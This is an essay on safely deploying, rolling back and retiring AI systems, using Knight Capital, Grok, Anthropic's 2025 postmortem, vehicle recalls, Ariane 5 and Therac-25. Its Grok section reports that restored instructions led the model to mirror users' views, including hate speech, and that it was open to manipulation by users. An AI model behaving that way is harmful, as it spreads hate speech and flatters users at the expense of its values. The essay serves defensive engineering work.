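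A similar accident could happen with an AI system. Suppose a refunds agent once had a setting, `policy: B`, that loaded holiday instructions telling it to approve every refund. A year later, engineers reuse B for a loyalty scheme and send new instructions to eight servers, but one server doesn't get them. That server still loads the holiday instructions and approves every refund. Comparing the servers' weights wouldn't reveal the error, because all eight have identical weights, but comparing digests of the instructions each server was actually using would.

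Spot checks would be a poor substitute. Checking two of the eight servers at random has a 25% chance of finding the bad one. In a fleet of 2,000 with one bad machine, checking 100 finds it only 5% of the time. Comparing digests takes little enough work to do on every machine.

### What the SEC's order leaves out

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about accidents in web systems, warns against using the SEC's order as an accident analysis. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he points out that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with its rules. That comparison lists what Knight didn't do, but it doesn't explain why the people involved thought they were doing the work properly, which another company would need to know to avoid the same mistake.

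Allspaw particularly wants to know why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. A dashboard may have shown success, or the deployment tool may have given no error. The right remedy depends on the answer, because if a faulty dashboard misled the technician, a second technician looking at it would probably have been misled too. Allspaw also asks whether staff had seen emails like these before and whether they had any reason to trust them. A team that gets hundreds of meaningless emails a day would probably ignore these 97 as well.

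He also warns against judging the precautions by the size of the loss. If Knight had lost $1,000, few people would have called its procedures reckless, even though they would have been the same.

This is a good objection to the claim that a second reviewer would have saved Knight, which the order doesn't establish. It casts much less doubt on the sequence of events, because Allspaw doesn't dispute that the old code was still there, that Knight reused the flag or that one server lacked the new code. Those facts are enough to justify deleting old code and giving new features new flags. A commenter on his post adds that a trading firm needs independent limits on its orders whatever the cause of a fault. That seems right, because such limits work even if nobody learns what the technician was thinking.

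People who accept the order's facts still disagree about which mistake was worst. In jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, J. R. Varma ranks the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 as the worst and the missing second reviewer as perhaps the least serious. He has a point about the size of the loss. Missing the eighth server made an accident possible, but with a working counter that server would have mishandled the orders and then stopped when they were filled. Still, testing every unused feature after every change is a lot of work, and deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have made the test unnecessary.

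### Old instructions in Grok

Grok's failure in July 2025 did involve an AI model. According to xAI, the cause was again something old that was still available, in this case deprecated instructions that an update brought back. In a statement quoted by Engadget, xAI said the change was in an "upstream code path", so the fault was apparently in software that ran before the model received its input.

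To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how Grok's behaviour changed. It identified three passages. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of a user's post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any views the user had already expressed, including hate speech.

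None of these passages is obviously an order to praise Hitler, so a reviewer who saw them in a list of changes might have approved them. A manifest would have helped only if somebody had treated any unexpected change in the instructions as a reason to stop. Comparing digests suits this purpose because it flags any change to the text, however harmless it looks.

xAI had reason to prefer a story about a stray update to one about the model. Elon Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was different. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which made it open to manipulation. The two accounts can both be true, since instructions to match a user's tone would make a model more compliant. But they point to different repairs. If the model itself gives in too easily, deleting the old instructions leaves part of the problem in place.

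xAI said it removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see what the company intends to run. It doesn't let them confirm that the live system uses that text and nothing else, and on xAI's own account, this was the kind of difference that caused the failure.

### Retiring a version

At both Knight and xAI, software could still reach old material, so retiring a version should make it hard to start by accident. Retirement takes several steps, and their order matters.

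Engineers should first stop sending requests to the old version and shut down the running copies. They then revoke its credentials, such as the refunds agent's key to the payment system, and withdraw its approval so that a signature check will reject it if a machine tries to load it. They delete the files last, because deleting them doesn't stop a copy that is already running.

The company has to delete the model from the registry, along with any copies on local disks, in caches, in standard images for setting up new machines, and in backups. It should also delete old instructions, adapters, filters and configuration entries. Investigators may later need to examine the retired version, so the company can keep one archived copy where no live machine can fetch it.

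Whoever retires a model must also decide how to handle requests that still use its name. These can return an error or, as with DeepSeek's retired Flash names, go to a newer model. An error breaks any program that still uses the name, but it also alerts the program's owner to the change. Redirection is better for a tool that suggests email subject lines, because the tool keeps working. An agent that can spend money should get the error, because its owner approved the retired model and not the replacement.

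A company should never reuse a retired flag or name with a new meaning. It can keep a permanent list of retired flags and names and set its release tool to block any release that uses them. This takes almost no effort, because a new feature can always have a new flag. Had Knight used a new flag, orders on its eighth server would probably have failed or gone out without the new feature, and either would have cost much less than running Power Peg.

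The final step is to confirm the deletion on every machine, which is hard if the inventory has contained errors. In the invented fleet of 2,000, suppose that a class C machine was listed as class B and received the class B model. Somebody later corrects the record. When engineers retire the model, they send the deletion command to every machine listed as class B, so this machine doesn't receive it. The model remains there even though the inventory is now correct and the progress report shows complete success.

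The company should therefore query all 2,000 machines for the models they hold, including machines that were never supposed to have this one. Ford's audit of installed software, described in the next section, is an example of checking the machines themselves. A machine that doesn't respond should count as unfinished. In this fleet, 99.95% completion means that one machine is unfinished, the same number that Knight missed.

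### Rolling back

When a new version malfunctions, engineers usually want to go back to the last one that worked. Knight's engineers tried this while the router was flooding the market with orders. According to the SEC order reproduced on Kitchen Soap, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders with the reused flag now activated it there too, so the rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight.

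Allspaw argues that trying a rollback was unsurprising, and he is probably right. Engineers often roll back because it usually works. It failed here because the old version was safe only with the old orders, and by then the flag meant something else.

AI systems have the same weakness. An older refunds agent may send amounts in dollars to the `issue_refund` tool, which now takes cents. When it enters 50 for a $50 refund, the customer gets 50 cents. If the tool had instead changed from cents to dollars, an older agent entering 5,000 for a $50 refund would pay out $5,000. Every digest matches because the restored agent is the same version that worked last month, but the tool has changed since then.

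Redeploying an old version can also bring back outdated safeguards. GitLab warns its engineers to rerun only the latest deployment job, because an older one would install an older package and could undo security fixes. Before starting the job, they have to compare its version code with the current list of changes. With an AI system, an older package might restore a filter with a known weakness, or instructions that the company withdrew after a complaint.

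Restoring the old weights while keeping the new safeguards may create a combination that nobody has tested. A filter written for version 7 may look for warnings in a format that version 6 doesn't use, and so let everything through. Five sets of weights and five filters make 25 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. Instead, at each release, a company can test the previous weights with the current instructions, tools and safeguards, and approve that combination as its own release. This is why `roll_back_to` in the manifest above points to 6b, which has the weights of release 6 and current versions of everything else.

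During an incident, the engineer should first decide whether to stop the system. If it is doing harm and people can manage without it for an hour, stopping it is safer than replacing it in a hurry. Stopping would have cost Knight some business, but its router was losing around $10 million a minute. If the system can't be stopped, as with software keeping a vehicle on the road, the engineer should try the approved rollback on one machine with real requests before deploying it to the rest.

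When rolling back, the engineer should select the release by its digest rather than by the alias "previous". If somebody has already rolled back once, "previous" may now point to the faulty release.

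## Sending an update only to the machines it was built for

After engineers approve a version of an AI system, the release tool selects the machines that will receive it by applying a rule to a description of the company's fleet. An error in the rule or the description can send the approved version to machines it doesn't suit.

### How a release tool picks its targets

A rule for a class B release might look like this:

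```yaml
hardware_class: B
region: north
role: production
channel: stable
```

The tool compares each line with the data it has on each machine. The hardware class usually comes from an inventory record, which a person or a program entered in a database when the machine arrived. If a technician later replaces the machine's AI chips with newer ones and doesn't update the record, the tool will keep sending models built for the old chips.

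The role is a label that engineers attach to a machine and can change in seconds. They can also easily copy it without noticing. An engineer who sets up a test server by cloning a production server's configuration also copies the label `role: production`, so the test server will receive the next production release.

An update channel works like a subscription. Machines on a stable channel get finished releases, while those on an early channel get trial versions. Some updates reach a machine only if its administrator asks for them. Microsoft (2024), for example, offers Windows Server 2025 as an optional upgrade to machines running the 2019 and 2022 editions. Channels mostly go wrong because people forget about them, so a machine that joined the early channel for a week's trial may still be on it two years later.

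A tool can also read hardware identifiers and driver versions from the machine itself. These are more trustworthy because nobody types them in, but the rule still has to handle them correctly. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 22H2 known issues and notifications* (2024) describes an Intel audio driver that could crash Windows 11 on certain processors. The faulty versions were 10.29.0.5152 and 10.30.0.5152, and Microsoft stopped offering Windows 11 to machines that had either of them. Intel fixed the problem in versions 10.29.0.5714 and 10.30.0.5714. A rule that allowed the upgrade on any machine with version 10.29.0.5714 or later would let through the faulty 10.30.0.5152, because 30 is greater than 29. Microsoft warns that 10.30 versions of this driver are not newer than 10.29 versions, and its own block avoids the error by naming the two faulty versions. Drivers for AI chips also have version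 numbers, so a rule for an AI release could contain the same mistake.

Broad descriptions of hardware are convenient but rough. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that Tesla sent a new version of its AI driving software to cars with HW4, one generation of its onboard computer. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Time to Display Video from Rearview Camera* (2026), a bulletin about a rear-view camera fault in cars with the older HW3, lists the models and years but calls the list "a general approximation". A mechanic has to look up each car's vehicle identification number (VIN) to find out whether the bulletin applies.

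The rule can also be wrong even when all the data is right. Leaving out a line makes the rule match more machines, so without `role: production` the release above would also go to test servers. Rules that exclude machines are riskier than rules that include them, because they also match classes added later. A rule for "every class except A" will match class D when the company buys its first class D machines next year. In Kubernetes, such a rule also matches machines that have no class label.

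The release tool can list the machines that the rule selects and compare that list with the one for the previous release. A reviewer is unlikely to read 500 machine names carefully, but can easily look into two new ones.

Gateways make a similar choice for every request, and they can get it wrong even when each server has the right model. The next section covers a case in which Anthropic misrouted requests this way.

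### Copilot on Windows Server

After Microsoft released an update to its Edge browser on 28 March 2024, people running Windows Server 2022 found Microsoft Copilot listed among their installed apps. Microsoft acknowledged that the update "might incorrectly install" a package that prepared some machines for Copilot but was "not intended for all devices". *Copilot automatically installs on Windows Server 2022* (Windows Latest, 2024) reported that, in tests, Edge 123 added the entry to every edition of Windows.

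Windows Latest gives the package's size as 8 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model, and Microsoft says it ran no code and collected no data. So part of an AI product reached the wrong machines, but no AI system started on them. The same targeting error with a working agent would have been much more serious, since servers often hold a company's databases and its customers' files.

Microsoft hasn't publicly explained how the mistake happened. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Copilot app in Windows Server was a mistake* (2024) calls the package a leftover from Microsoft's tests of Copilot in previews of Windows Server 2025. That doesn't fit very well, because ordinary Windows 10 and 11 machines received it too. A simpler explanation is that the package was inside an Edge update and went to every machine that received the update. Those included servers, where administrators use Edge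 but the Copilot package didn't belong.

A company could repeat this mistake by bundling an AI agent with its monitoring software, which belongs on every machine, including the backup server. The agent doesn't belong on all of them, so the release tool should apply a separate targeting rule to each part of a bundle.

Microsoft opened an entry for the problem on 16 April, 19 days after the release. An Edge version released on 18 April no longer installed the package on any device, but it did not remove the package from servers that already had it. A version released on 26 April removed it from those servers, while Microsoft was still working on a fix for some ordinary PCs. The servers' owners could see the problem because Copilot appeared in a list of apps. Without that listing, an 8-kilobyte package might have stayed much longer.

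### OpenAI's incident of 9 July 2025

A release can also reach the wrong machines because the engineer who chose them was mistaken about what they do. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that the company deployed to a control-plane cluster, a group of machines that manages the work of other machines. This cluster mainly managed low-priority work, but it also managed some of the models answering customers.

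Requests to the gpt-4.1-mini model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and error rates in ChatGPT's search feature rose for about 35 minutes. OpenAI rolled back the change. The case involved an outage of AI models in service, but OpenAI doesn't report that any of them ran on the wrong machine or gave answers in another model's place.

OpenAI doesn't say how production work ended up on that cluster, or whether the engineers who deployed the change knew about it. If they thought the cluster handled only low-priority work, a message asking them to confirm that they wanted to send the change to the low-priority cluster would have been useless, because they would have said yes.

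A better check looks at what the cluster is currently running. If it has 990 low-priority jobs and 10 production jobs, the release tool should treat it as a production cluster, because those 10 jobs determine how much harm a bad change can do. OpenAI instead chose to make the cluster's label accurate. It added safeguards to keep production models off the cluster and began moving the existing ones to a control plane for production. This is probably the stronger remedy, since every engineer can then rely on the label without checking. But the label stays accurate only while the safeguards work, so a company with a risky agent might want to check the cluster's jobs as well.

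OpenAI also said it was building a circuit breaker, a mechanism to stop large unintended changes. Suppose the invented fleet's inventory lists 500 of its 2,000 machines as class B, and a circuit breaker stops any class B release that matches more than 550. If an engineer forgets the line for hardware class and the rule matches all 2,000, the circuit breaker stops the release. But if 5 of the 500 are really class C, the release still matches 500 machines, so the circuit breaker lets it through.

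### Installed, or only recorded as installed

After a release, a person or program records which version each machine now has, which is a separate step from installing it. In a vehicle-update tool documented by ZF, a supplier to vehicle makers, a technician updates the vehicle outside the tool and then enters the new package in the tool's records. If the technician is interrupted before making the entry, the vehicle has the new software but the record still shows the old version. The opposite error, in which the record shows software that the vehicle doesn't have, is more dangerous when that software fixes a safety fault.

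Ford found many errors of that kind. In late 2024, one of its quality forums asked for an audit of vehicles that dealers had repaired with new software during recalls. Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives results for two of those recalls, and a companion filing of the same title covers a third.

| Ford campaign | Repairs with the correct software | Repairs without it |
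|---|---|---|
| 22S65 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 23S16 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 22S27 | 86.1% | 13.9% |

In the worst campaign, about one repair in seven had left a vehicle with software that didn't fix the safety defect, although Ford had recorded the repair as done. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries from this. The filings don't mention AI models, but a release tool for AI systems keeps the same kind of record.

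Ford's account suggests how the records went wrong. Technicians install the software with a service tool, and for some vehicles the software on the tool didn't match the campaign's release. A technician with an outdated tool could follow every instruction, see the installation succeed and honestly record a repair. Something similar could happen in a data centre that keeps local copies of models to save time. If the local copy of the refunds agent is a month old, every server that fetches it will install the wrong version and report success.

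The audit was slow partly because Ford at first lacked the data to confirm which vehicles had the correct software. Its team had to build a database of the successive part numbers for each campaign's software, because a vehicle that no longer has the exact version in the campaign may have a newer one that also contains the fix. An AI company likewise has to keep a list of which versions contain a fix. If it released version 7 of an agent to fix a fault, a machine running version 8 is probably fine, but one running version 5 isn't. Ford took about three months from the first formal review to the results. A company that has kept such a list, and whose machines can report digests of what they are running, could do the same audit in minutes.

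Ford doesn't explain how it determined what software each vehicle was running. The best evidence comes from the vehicle itself, because the service tool's log could repeat the tool's mistake. For the same reason, an AI operator should count a machine as updated only after the machine reports what it is running. The log can also usefully record "sent" and "installation succeeded", but in separate columns.

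### Audi's 19 missed vehicles

Ford's audit started with vehicles that its records showed as repaired, so it couldn't find any that had never been on the list. Volkswagen Group of America's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-212* (2023) describes some Audi Q7s that had never been on such a list. Their camera software was incompatible with a heating film for the camera on the windscreen, and the film could overheat and smoulder, or even set the car on fire.

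In a case that involved no AI model, Audi decided on a recall in November 2019, before any of the affected model had gone on sale outside Europe. Nineteen American cars left the ports without the right software, and human error kept them out of the recall. Audi believed it had held all the affected American cars at the ports and fixed them there. One American car smouldered in February 2020. Audi's American business came across one of the 19 in February 2023. Audi then checked the history of each car that might be affected, including factory rework and dealer visits, and found the others.

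Volkswagen Group of America's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-212* (2024) shows that only 14 of the 19 identified cars had received the repair by the end of April 2024, more than a year after the new recall began. An AI company can have the same difficulty correcting robots or laptops on customers' premises, which may be switched off or offline when it sends the correction.

The recall report also shows why production date is a poor way to target an update. The factory began using the new software on 15 November 2019, but the 19 cars have production dates as late as 20 November. A rule that covered only cars built before the changeover would apparently have missed at least one of them.

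To find machines missing from its inventory, a company needs a list from a different source. The finance department has records of how many servers the company bought, and network equipment records what is connected to it. If the invoices add up to 2,012 servers and the inventory lists 2,000, there may be 12 machines that receive no targeted releases and wouldn't receive the command to delete a dangerous model. Comparing the inventory with a copy of itself would find nothing, because both would have the same gaps.

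### How large a pilot group has to be

Companies often send a release to a pilot group first. If nothing goes wrong, they send it to more machines in stages, perhaps 100, then 500, then the whole fleet, pausing after each. A pilot can reveal a targeting error only if it includes a machine the error affects.

Suppose a release has a version for every hardware class, so all 2,000 machines in the invented fleet receive something and the 20 mislabelled ones receive the wrong version. If engineers pick a pilot group of 100 at random, each mislabelled machine has a 95% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.95^20, or 36%, so the pilot has about a 64% chance of including at least one. A pilot of 300 raises this to about 96%.

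A wrong machine can be included without anyone noticing, because some models run without errors on the wrong hardware. The last column of this table assumes that the fault shows on only half of the mislabelled machines.

| Machines in a random pilot | Chance of including at least one mislabelled machine | Chance that a fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 40% | 22% |
| 100 | 64% | 40% |
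| 300 | 96% | 79% |

A pilot that uses only machines engineers know to be correctly labelled cannot find the labelling error, however large it is. Engineers have good reasons to choose such machines, because they are nearby, somebody understands them, and a failure there doesn't disrupt important users. The pilot can still test whether the release works on class B hardware, but not whether the machines listed as class B are class B. Trying a model out on the company's own staff has the same limitation. Murphy and Underwood report a talk in which Microsoft's Brendan Burns said that Azure, the company's cloud business, validates new models partly by checking whether enough employees give the models' recommendations a thumbs-up. This check gives some evidence about the models but doesn't test whether the inventory is correct.

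A release to one class needs a pilot that covers a larger share of the machines. Of the 500 machines listed as class B, 5 are wrong, the same 1% error rate as in the whole fleet. A random pilot of 25 also covers the same 5% share, but it has only about a 23% chance of including a wrong machine, because there are only 5 to find instead of 20. A 95% chance would take about 225 machines, which is nearly half the class and probably too many for a pilot.

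If the company draws a new random pilot group of 100 machines from the whole fleet for each release, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of three successive groups will include a mislabelled machine. If it uses the same 100 machines every time, the chance stays at 64%. However, after each pilot that finds nothing, the release still goes to all 20 wrong machines.

Murphy and Underwood give two reasons why pilots work less well for machine-learning models than for ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, which changes over time, so a pilot may have to run long enough to disrupt the release schedule. Companies also tend to run several models at once, and these can influence each other, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison. These are strong objections to using a pilot to judge the quality of a model's answers. They matter less for targeting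 errors, because the mismatch exists from the start and a program can check for it by comparing the machine's hardware with the manifest, without reading any answers.

The company could make that comparison without a pilot, by reading the chip identifiers of all 2,000 machines before it sends anything. This would find every machine with the wrong chips. Pilots are more useful for differences that an identifier doesn't show. For example, the long and short forklifts may carry the same computer, in which case the chip identifiers won't show that a forklift is half a metre too long. A sensible pilot group would include some machines chosen at random and a few that are more likely to have bad records, such as those recently repaired or moved between departments.

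Staging also limits the damage from errors that nobody predicted. A first stage of 100 random machines will include one mislabelled machine on average, so an agent that causes harm on the wrong hardware will usually be able to do so on only one or two machines instead of 20. This works only if the new system does real work during the pause, which Knight Capital's new code apparently didn't.

### UN Regulation No. 156

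UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, already requires vehicle makers outside the United States to select update targets properly (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, EU official journal, 2021). It covers cars, lorries, trailers and some other vehicles if their software can be changed after they are built. The European Union requires it for approving new types of vehicle. The United States doesn't apply it, so it didn't govern the American repairs by Ford and Audi.

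The regulation requires a manufacturer to have a process for identifying the target vehicles for each update. Before issuing the update, the manufacturer must confirm that it is compatible with those vehicles and keep a record that lists them and confirms their compatibility. The manufacturer must be able to uniquely identify every software version and the relevant hardware, using data such as digests to detect changes. For vehicles that use the regulation's software identification numbers, it must be able to verify that the software on a component matches the number.

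A vehicle that receives updates over the air must check certain preconditions before it runs one, and if the update fails, it must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also show how the vehicle's user will learn whether the update succeeded. VDA (2020), guidance from the German car industry on over-the-air recalls, treats reporting after installation as part of the update process.

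An outside authority inspects the manufacturer's process and tests a sample vehicle. The certificate for the process lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate.

An AI operator could adopt much of this without a law requiring it. The target list is probably the most useful part and takes very little effort. The operator should store the names of the machines matched on the day of the release, so that an investigator can later find every machine that received a faulty model. Storing only a rule such as "class B, production" isn't enough, because the rule may match different machines next month. The regulation's definition of an update is also useful because it includes changes to configuration parameters. An AI company that adopted it would select the target machines for a new system prompt or a looser refund limit the same way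 it does for new weights.

The compatibility check can miss mislabelled machines because it can rely on outdated or incorrect records. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the English text, requires the manufacturer to assess the "last known software/hardware configuration" of the target vehicles. For a mislabelled machine, that recorded configuration is wrong. In the invented fleet, a company could check its records for all 500 machines listed as class B, find every one compatible and still send the release to the 5 that aren't. Vehicle manufacturers have a good reason to rely on records, since a car may be out of reach in an underground garage when they plan the update. A data-centre operator can usually query its machines on the day, so it should hold itself to a stricter standard.

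Compatibility is also weaker evidence that software is on the right machine for an AI system than for a car. The camera software in an Audi has one job, so it belongs in the car if it suits the camera and the heating film. A server that can run a refunds agent may still belong to the test team or connect to another company's payment system, so an AI operator would have to confirm the machine's role and network connections as well before a release.

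It's harder to judge whether AI operators should also have to be certified. Inspectors can notice that a company has no process for finding missing machines, a gap the company itself may miss for years. But they examine procedures and a sample, so they can overlook a bad inventory at a company with good procedures. There don't seem to be any published figures on whether the regulation has reduced the number of updates sent to the wrong vehicles. For a model that suggests words in emails, a stored target list and a report from each machine are probably enough. Outside inspection is easier to justify for agents that can move money or control machinery, where one misdirected release could cost far more than the inspection.

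## Testing a model on the hardware that will run it

A release can malfunction even on the machines its engineers chose for it if they tested it on different hardware. Software often depends on the machine around it in ways its developers never noticed. A calculation may work only while a sensor's readings stay below a certain value, or a fault may be harmless only because another device prevents it from causing damage. Developers have little reason to discover these dependencies while the software stays on its original hardware.

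### Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Two well-documented accidents show how this goes wrong, though neither involved an AI model. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which uses sensors and a computer to measure the rocket's motion. The system was almost the same as Ariane 4's, particularly its software.

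Part of that software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 it had been needed to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large, the conversion failed and the computer shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

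Engineers had known that conversions like this could fail. They found seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The project's partners agreed to this decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory.

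A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the artificial signals weren't precise enough to check the navigation. The Board accepted the project's reasons as technically valid but thought a less precise test with the real unit would have been better.

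The other accident involved a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that its manufacturer, AECL, reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

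The Therac-20's software contained the same error that investigators later linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. Nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents, because its interlocks had prevented injuries. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but gave no justification. An AECL manager told users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

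Both pieces of software had been safe because of a property of the old machine, and nobody had left the next team a written record that the software depended on it. Ariane's engineers could have done so, because they had already worked through the reasoning. This would have been harder at AECL, where apparently nobody knew that the interlocks were preventing harm from a software error. A log of how often the interlocks activated might have revealed the error.

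An AI model can depend on its machine in the same way. Suppose the model for the short forklifts sometimes requests too much speed in a turn, but nobody notices because their motor controller limits the speed. If engineers then put the model on a forklift whose controller has no limit, the forklift could tip over. The model's test record would look excellent, but Leveson and Turner point out that safety is a property of the whole system, so reused software isn't necessarily safe in a new one. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. An engineer who relies on a backup should check whether it would still work if the software failed.

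### Anthropic's three faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. It is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own AI systems. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and each kind of chip needs its own optimisations.

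From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming feature that let the model read up to 1 million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

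About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected less. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix everywhere on 18 September. It hasn't explained why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

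On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic removed the configuration on 2 September.

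The third fault came from the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. The fault could remove the most likely token from the model's choices. It traced back to an earlier problem with number formats.

### How rounding can change the likeliest word

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Models usually calculate in a 16-bit format called bf16 to save memory and time. Between 1 and 2, the numbers this format can represent are 1/128 apart, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. A 32-bit format has much finer steps.

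Suppose a refunds agent has to choose between the words "approve" and "decline". The model gets the score for "approve" by adding 0.0016 and then 0.0027 to 1, and the score for "decline" by adding 0.0041 to 1. Which word scores higher depends on the number format.

| Format | Score for "approve" | Score for "decline" | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.0043 | 1.0041 | "approve", 50.005% |
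| bf16 | 1 | 1.0078 | "decline", 50.2% |

In bf16, adding 0.0016 to the "approve" score of 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so both additions are lost. For "decline", 0.0041 is just over half a step, so the score rounds up to 1.0078. The order of addition also matters. If the chip added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.0043, and the "approve" score would round up to 1.0078 as well.

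Mixing the formats can cause a stranger error. Suppose two words have probabilities of 50.005% and 49.995% when calculated in 32 bits. One part of the software calculates in bf16 and gets 50.2% as the highest probability. Another part, working in 32 bits, keeps only words with at least that probability, so it discards both words, including the most likely one.

This is a simplified version of what happened on Anthropic's TPUs. Anthropic computed the probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Different operations then ranked different tokens highest, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround for requests at temperature zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token.

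In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. This exposed a different fault that the workaround had been hiding, much as the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden its software error. The fault was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and model configurations.

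The top-k fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k operation, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company undid the change for all three and later switched to an exact top-k operation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

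A missing token does limited harm in conversation. If the most likely word is "large" and the model writes "big", nobody will notice. But if a refunds agent gives a 97% probability to "decline" as the next word and that word is missing, it will probably approve the refund.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking answers by hand and sending releases to pilot groups first before these faults occurred. It says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

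An average score can easily hide a fault like the routing error. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark when its requests reach the right servers and 60% when they reach the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. Sending all 1,000 questions straight to the wrong servers would reveal the full 20-point drop. A company should therefore test each group of servers separately, as well as through the gateway that customers use.

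Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also planned better debugging tools and continuous quality checks on its live systems. These changes are sensible, but it's hard to know how well they work because Anthropic hasn't published how sensitive the new evaluations are. The postmortem covers only answer quality and gives no figures on whether the faults changed how often Claude refused harmful requests.

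### Different chips and batch sizes

Small numerical differences also occur when nothing is broken. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups with bf16, but didn't vary with 32-bit numbers.

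Nine points is only about three questions in this competition, which has 30. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Individual answers change much more than averages do. In one example, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while on another set-up "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each new word depends on the words before it, so after one word changes, the rest of the answer may be quite different.

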